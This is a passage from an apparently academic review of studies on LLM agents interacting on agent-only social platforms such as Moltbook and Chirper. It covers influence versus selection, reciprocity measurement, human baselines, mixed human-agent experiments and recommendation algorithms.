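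- *Commenting.* They compared an agent's 20 posts before a comment with its 20 posts after it. The later posts were no closer, on average, to the post on which the agent had commented. The result was similar for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's agents have "profound individual inertia" and interact without influencing each other. The comparisons with shuffled votes and random posts are a strength, since neither Chirper study included similar comparisons in its test for influence. But these tests could easily miss influence that exists.

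An agent that comments on 100 posts a day can't move noticeably towards all of them, because the posts differ from one another. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments, so they may dominate the test if they also wrote enough posts to qualify. The test also requires at least 40 posts from an agent in under two weeks, while the average author wrote between seven and eight. Accounts this prolific may be unusually repetitive, as the drift results suggest.

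Selection can also hide influence. Suppose an agent becomes interested in encryption, writes about it for a day, comments on a post about it and then moves on. Its posts before the comment are similar to the post it commented on, and its later posts would normally be less similar. If reading the post keeps the agent on the subject a little longer, this influence may cancel out the normal drift away from it. Comparing with random posts from the same day doesn't correct for this, because the agent didn't choose those posts out of a passing interest.

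The feedback test assumes that agents see and remember the votes they receive, which depends on each agent's software. The result may therefore reflect that software rather than how the model responds to approval. The lack of movement towards the platform's average also does not rule out influence within small groups, since agents could copy their neighbours while moving further from everyone else.

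Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The researchers infer that the agents lack a shared memory. But only a third of these posts received comments, compared with 81% of all posts in their data, so many agents may never have seen the questions.

The platforms differ enough that both conclusions could be right. Chirper runs every agent with a memory and without further instructions from its user, whereas on Moltbook the operator decides whether an agent has a memory and whether to give it further instructions. The Moltbook data also cover only 12 days, while the Chirper regressions with the instrument showed no significant influence in the first 32 weeks. The Moltbook study might therefore have found no influence even if agents on both platforms responded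 to each other in the same way.

### An experiment with randomised feeds

Experimenters could separate influence from selection by letting agents choose whom to follow and then randomising what they read. Each agent would run twice from the same saved state, with the same model, description and memory. Its feed would contain posts by the accounts it had chosen in one run and by randomly chosen accounts in the other. All the posts would come from an archive, so the accounts couldn't change in response to the agent.

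Suppose agents' similarity to the accounts they chose rises from 0.30 to 0.42 in a run where they read those accounts, and from 0.30 to 0.36 in a run where they read others (invented figures). Reading the chosen accounts caused 0.06 of the 0.12 rise. The other 0.06 would have happened anyway, perhaps because the agents and their chosen accounts run on the same model. The initial similarity can't explain the difference between the runs, because it is the same in both.

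To measure selection, the experimenters would randomise which accounts an agent is shown and record which ones it follows. They could also have a model rewrite an account's posts in a more masculine or feminine style while keeping the topics the same. If agents then followed the account more or less often depending on the agents' own style, gendered language itself would be affecting the choice. If not, the association that Fadaei and colleagues found probably came from shared topics or something else correlated with the language.

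Archived posts leave out mutual influence, in which two agents gradually change each other. Studying it would require live populations, some with chosen feeds and some with random ones, and each population would count as one observation. Chirper's owner could run such an experiment, but the results would apply to the models in use at the time. To explain what happened on Chirper in 2023 and 2024, researchers would have to identify and obtain the models its agents were using then.

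## From agent-only results to mixed platforms

Even a perfect experiment on Chirper would describe only how agents behave among agents. Whether its results transfer depends on where a researcher wants to apply them:

- **Other agent-only settings.** The models, software and instructions must be similar enough to produce the same behaviour.
- **Mixed platforms.** The researcher must also know how agents act towards people and how people respond.
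- **Human society.** The agents must behave like people in whatever respect is under study.

Results can fail to hold even on the same platform at a later date. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. The time over which posts attracted comments followed the same pattern in all seven monthly samples. But the maximum depth of discussions clustered around one value at launch and around two values over the longer period.

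### What an agent-only study can't observe

Suppose the share of agents' replies that are hostile depends on how many people are around:

hostile share of agents' replies = a + b × human share

On an agent-only platform the human share is zero, so a study there observes only *a*. If *a* is 12%, agents on a platform that is 90% human would be hostile in 4.8% of their replies if *b* is −8 percentage points, and in 19.2% if *b* is +8 points. The agent-only data fit both cases equally well, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of *a* more precise.

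An all-human sample can't be used to estimate *b* either, because it contains no agents. It also doesn't show how people behave around agents. If the hostile share of people's replies is *c* + *d* × human share, an all-human sample gives only the sum *c* + *d*. If that sum is 4%, people might be hostile in 4% of replies whatever the human share, or in nearly 10% when almost everyone else is an agent.

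A researcher might still try to predict a half-human platform by averaging the two samples, which gives 8%. If all accounts reply equally often, the true average differs from this prediction by

human share × agent share × (b − d)

If *b* is +8 points and *d* is −6, the difference is 0.5 × 0.5 × 14, or 3.5 points, so the true average is 11.5%. Measuring that average on a real mixed platform would give only b − d. To find *b* and *d* separately, the researcher needs to know which replies came from agents.

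The straight-line relationship between human share and behaviour is itself an assumption. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Moltbook with Social.AI, an app where agents respond to a human user at the centre of every interaction. Earlier research found that this arrangement burdened users with conversational obligations and felt like surveillance. The human share of such a network is close to zero, so the equation would predict nearly the same behaviour as on an agent-only platform, yet the agents direct their attention at the one person present.

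### Similar curves can have different causes

De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit because the two sites work similarly. They first removed posts flooded with spam, which were under 1% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

Activity on both Moltbook and Reddit is *heavy-tailed*, meaning most posts get little attention and a few get a lot. Among Moltbook's larger discussions, the number of posts with *x* comments falls roughly as x to the power −2.22. Reddit's exponents are between −1.7 and −1.9, so very large discussions are relatively rarer on Moltbook.

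The difference is clearer in upvotes. Average upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments on Reddit, but on Moltbook they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes could explain this, but downvotes make up only 0.31% of votes. They also found that the exponent stayed below 1 regardless of the author's standing or the post's age, and they call the pattern a genuine and stable signature of AI agents.

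Their checks make it likely that the pattern on Moltbook is real, but don't show that it holds for agents elsewhere. They also didn't test whether repeat commenters could explain it. Suppose discussions with 10 comments involve 10 agents, discussions with 1,000 comments involve 400, and every participant upvotes the post once. Upvotes would then grow as the number of comments to the power of 0.80, even though every agent approved of every discussion it joined. Comparing upvotes with the number of different commenters would test this explanation.

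Agent and human discussions may produce similar curves for different reasons. In human discussions on Reddit and Twitter, depth and width are inversely related after adjusting for the number of comments. Moltbook shows almost the same relation, but De Marzo and colleagues trace it to threads that get wider but hardly any deeper as they grow. The typical larger discussion is three levels deep. Someone who compared only the curves could miss this difference and conclude that agents converse like people.

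### Reciprocity on Moltbook and Chirper

*Reciprocity* is the share of ties that go both ways. Li found a reciprocity of 1.09% on Moltbook. Of 68,207 ties in which one agent had commented on another's post, 742 belonged to mutual pairs. Li compares this with 20–30% in human networks and concludes that agents reciprocate 23 times less. But other studies of Moltbook report very different figures.

| Study | What counts as a tie | Period | Reciprocity |
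|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Commenting on another agent's post | First two weeks | 1.09% |
| Feng and colleagues | Commenting between pairs of agents | First month | 2.9% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Commenting on a post or replying to a comment | To 4 February | 12.9% |
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | Commenting on a post or replying to a comment | First 3.5 days | 19.7% |

Differences in how the studies define a tie probably explain much of this. If one agent comments on another's post and the post's author replies to the comment, the two studies that count replies record a mutual tie. Li doesn't, because the post's author hasn't commented on a *post* by the other agent.

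Li's data also lack an author for 39% of comments. This lowers reciprocity, because a mutual tie no longer looks mutual when either half is missing. The comment flood of 5 February probably lowered it further by adding ties that nobody returned.

The choice of human baseline also affects whether agents appear to reciprocate far less than people or about equally often. Compared with the lower end of Li's human range, the 19.7% figure would suggest that agents reciprocate about as much as people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* instead uses a human range of 30–70%. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30–60% for interactions on Reddit and 22% for follows on Twitter.

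Hashemi and Macy report that reciprocity on Chirper is similar to that in human networks, but they measured follows. A follow takes one action and lasts until the agent cancels it. To return a comment as Li defines it, an agent must come across a post by the other agent and choose to comment on it. On Moltbook, 85.9% of first contacts were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which suggests that agents mostly respond to new posts in the feed.

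The same agents on the same site could therefore have low reciprocity in comments and ordinary reciprocity in follows. The platforms also differ, since Chirper's software suggests accounts for each agent to follow. Neither figure describes agents in general. Even Li's 1.09% is about 80 times the rate expected if agents chose whom to comment on at random, though a few very active accounts could explain part of the difference.

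*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) also describes reciprocity as suppressed. Hou and Ji compared Moltbook's network with rewired versions in which each agent kept its number of ties but had different partners. Nearly every pattern of ties among three agents was rarer on the real platform.

That result is odd because rewiring doesn't change the total number of ties. If some groups of three have fewer ties, others must have more. Hou and Ji counted these patterns in a random sample of 5,000 of the 17,417 agents. The sample may have missed some of the best-connected agents, which would make almost every pattern look rare.

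### The trouble with human baselines

Hou and Ji took their human figures from studies published between 2006 and 2017, one of which maps links between Wikipedia articles rather than people. These figures are old enough to predate language-model agents. A fresh sample from Reddit would match Moltbook's period better, but some of the accounts counted as human would be agents. The best available comparison would probably apply the same code and the same definition of a tie to Moltbook and to Reddit threads from before 2022, although differences between the two sites would remain.

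Some comparisons between agents and people measure only the agents. Feng and colleagues tested whether agents write about the interests in their own descriptions. Only 5.8% of agents' posts exceeded a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings of posts and descriptions would exceed. They contrast this with people, whose behaviour they say typically follows their stated interests. But they cite psychological theory for that claim and don't measure how well people's posts match their profiles. A person whose profile mentions only sailing may also post mostly about other things.

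### Agents trained on human text

Agents are never free of human influence, because their models learned from text that people wrote. This influence matters only for some questions.

An agent whose model was trained on thousands of quarrels about cycling may reply angrily to a post about road tax. The training makes that reply more likely, but it is part of what the agent is, as upbringing is part of a person. In a study of how such agents behave, the angry reply is a result. If an operator tells the agent during the study to get angry about road tax, the reply may show only what the operator wanted, and agent-only environments should remove this confound. Training also can't explain a difference between experimental conditions when every agent runs on the same model.

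Hou and Ji say Moltbook is best understood as a hybrid human–AI system, since people write the agents' prompts and objectives. This objection is stronger than the one about training, because operators can change those prompts during the study.

Training matters much more for claims about what humans and agents have in common. Attention to posts on Moltbook fades at roughly the rate seen on Twitter, and De Marzo and colleagues suggest that universal mechanisms govern attention among both humans and agents. But the agents learned from human conversations, so they are not an independent second case. They may have learned the pattern from people, or attention may fade similarly on both sites because new posts keep displacing old ones. Comparing models with different training data could help separate these explanations.

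### Experiments with a known mix

Researchers can learn how people and agents affect each other by putting known numbers of both into the same groups. An early example is *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), which recruited 4,000 people for a game on 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. In some networks, simple bots held three of the positions. Bots that sometimes chose at random and occupied central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. They also changed how the people played with each other.

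Those bots followed fixed rules and had no language model, and the experiment had no all-bot groups. It therefore shows how a few bots affect people, but not how people affect agents that can adapt what they write.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, compared all-human, all-AI and mixed networks. They placed 879 people and AI agents in five-by-five grids, where participants repeatedly chose, rewrote and passed on short stories. At first, the all-AI networks produced more creative and more diverse stories than the others. Over time, however, the mixed networks became more diverse than the all-AI ones, a reversal that an agent-only experiment could not have predicted.

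The effect of adding agents to a platform may also depend on whether the platform labels them. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 people chose partners from small groups of humans and language-model bots. The bots behaved more generously than the humans. When the bots' identity was hidden, people did not favour them and often attributed the bots' behaviour to humans. When the bots were labelled, people chose them less at first but more as they learned how each kind of partner behaved.

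A fuller experiment could use groups of 20 accounts, with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 run by people and the rest by agents. All agents would use the same model and instructions. The researchers would assign people to groups at random and show which accounts are human and which are agents in only half of the mixed groups.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Agents in all-agent groups and agents in mixed groups | How the presence of people changes agents |
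| People in all-human groups and people in mixed groups | How the presence of agents changes people |
| Mixed groups with different human shares | Whether these effects grow steadily or appear all at once |
| Mixed groups with and without visible labels | How knowledge of account types changes both |
| All-human groups and all-agent groups | The total difference between the two populations, but not how either reacts to the other |

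Testing only one mixed condition would be risky, because the effect of adding people may not be linear. Suppose that, in groups of 20, agents are hostile in 12% of replies among themselves but in 7% whenever at least five people are present. A researcher with only the all-agent and half-human groups who assumed a linear trend would predict 4.5% for groups with 15 people, when the true rate would still be 7%.

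Each group would count as one observation. Researchers who can't establish account types would have to use Overman and colleagues' method and deal with the problems caused by uncertain detector scores. Even when account types are known, results from groups of 20 may not hold on a platform where rankings determine which of a million posts people see.

### Do recommendation algorithms carry over?

Transfer can also fail in the other direction, when methods built for people are used on agents. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested this on Moltbook in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* They trained recommendation methods on nine weeks of activity and used them to predict which new communities an agent would join in the tenth. The table gives the share of those communities that appeared among a method's ten recommendations, averaged over agents.

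| Basis of the recommendation | Share found |
|---|---|
| Communities with many of the same members as the agent's own (ItemKNN) | 2.36% |
| The most popular communities | 2.32% |
| A taste profile learned from each agent's history (BPR-MF) | 1.53% |
| Communities chosen by agents with similar histories | 1.52% |
| Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.56% |
| Similarity to the agent's description | 0.11% |

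Recommending whatever was popular worked as well as any personalised method. The learned taste profiles did even worse for agents with at least 100 posts and comments, so too little data can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may have weaker lasting preferences than people. They also found that predictions didn't get worse as the gap between training and test grew from one week to four, whereas predictions for people usually do.

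The evidence for weak preferences is limited, however. ItemKNN, which uses each agent's history, tended to rank the first correct community higher than the popularity list did. The test also counts only *new* communities. In Feng and colleagues' data, 85.6% of agents took part in just one community, so the test leaves out the agents with the steadiest habits. An agent that spent all ten weeks discussing encryption would have a very stable interest, but the test would not count it. The longer gaps also include only agents that stayed active, and their number fell from 4,677 to 1,895.

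Li and colleagues also did not run the same test on people. They note that LightGCN, a method that reached 3.2% on Moltbook with twenty recommendations, had earlier reached 3.3% on a dataset of Amazon books. The tasks differ, but the low accuracy on Moltbook may not be specific to agents.

They warn that agents on human platforms could spoil both the data used to train recommendation systems and the scores used to judge them. For example, if a method finds 20% of what people want but only 2% of what agents choose, its average score falls to 14.6% when agents make up 30% of users, even though it serves people as well as before. Agents on a human platform might be easier to predict than this, however. An agent that shops or reads for its owner may follow the owner's tastes, in which case a method built for people might predict its choices quite well.
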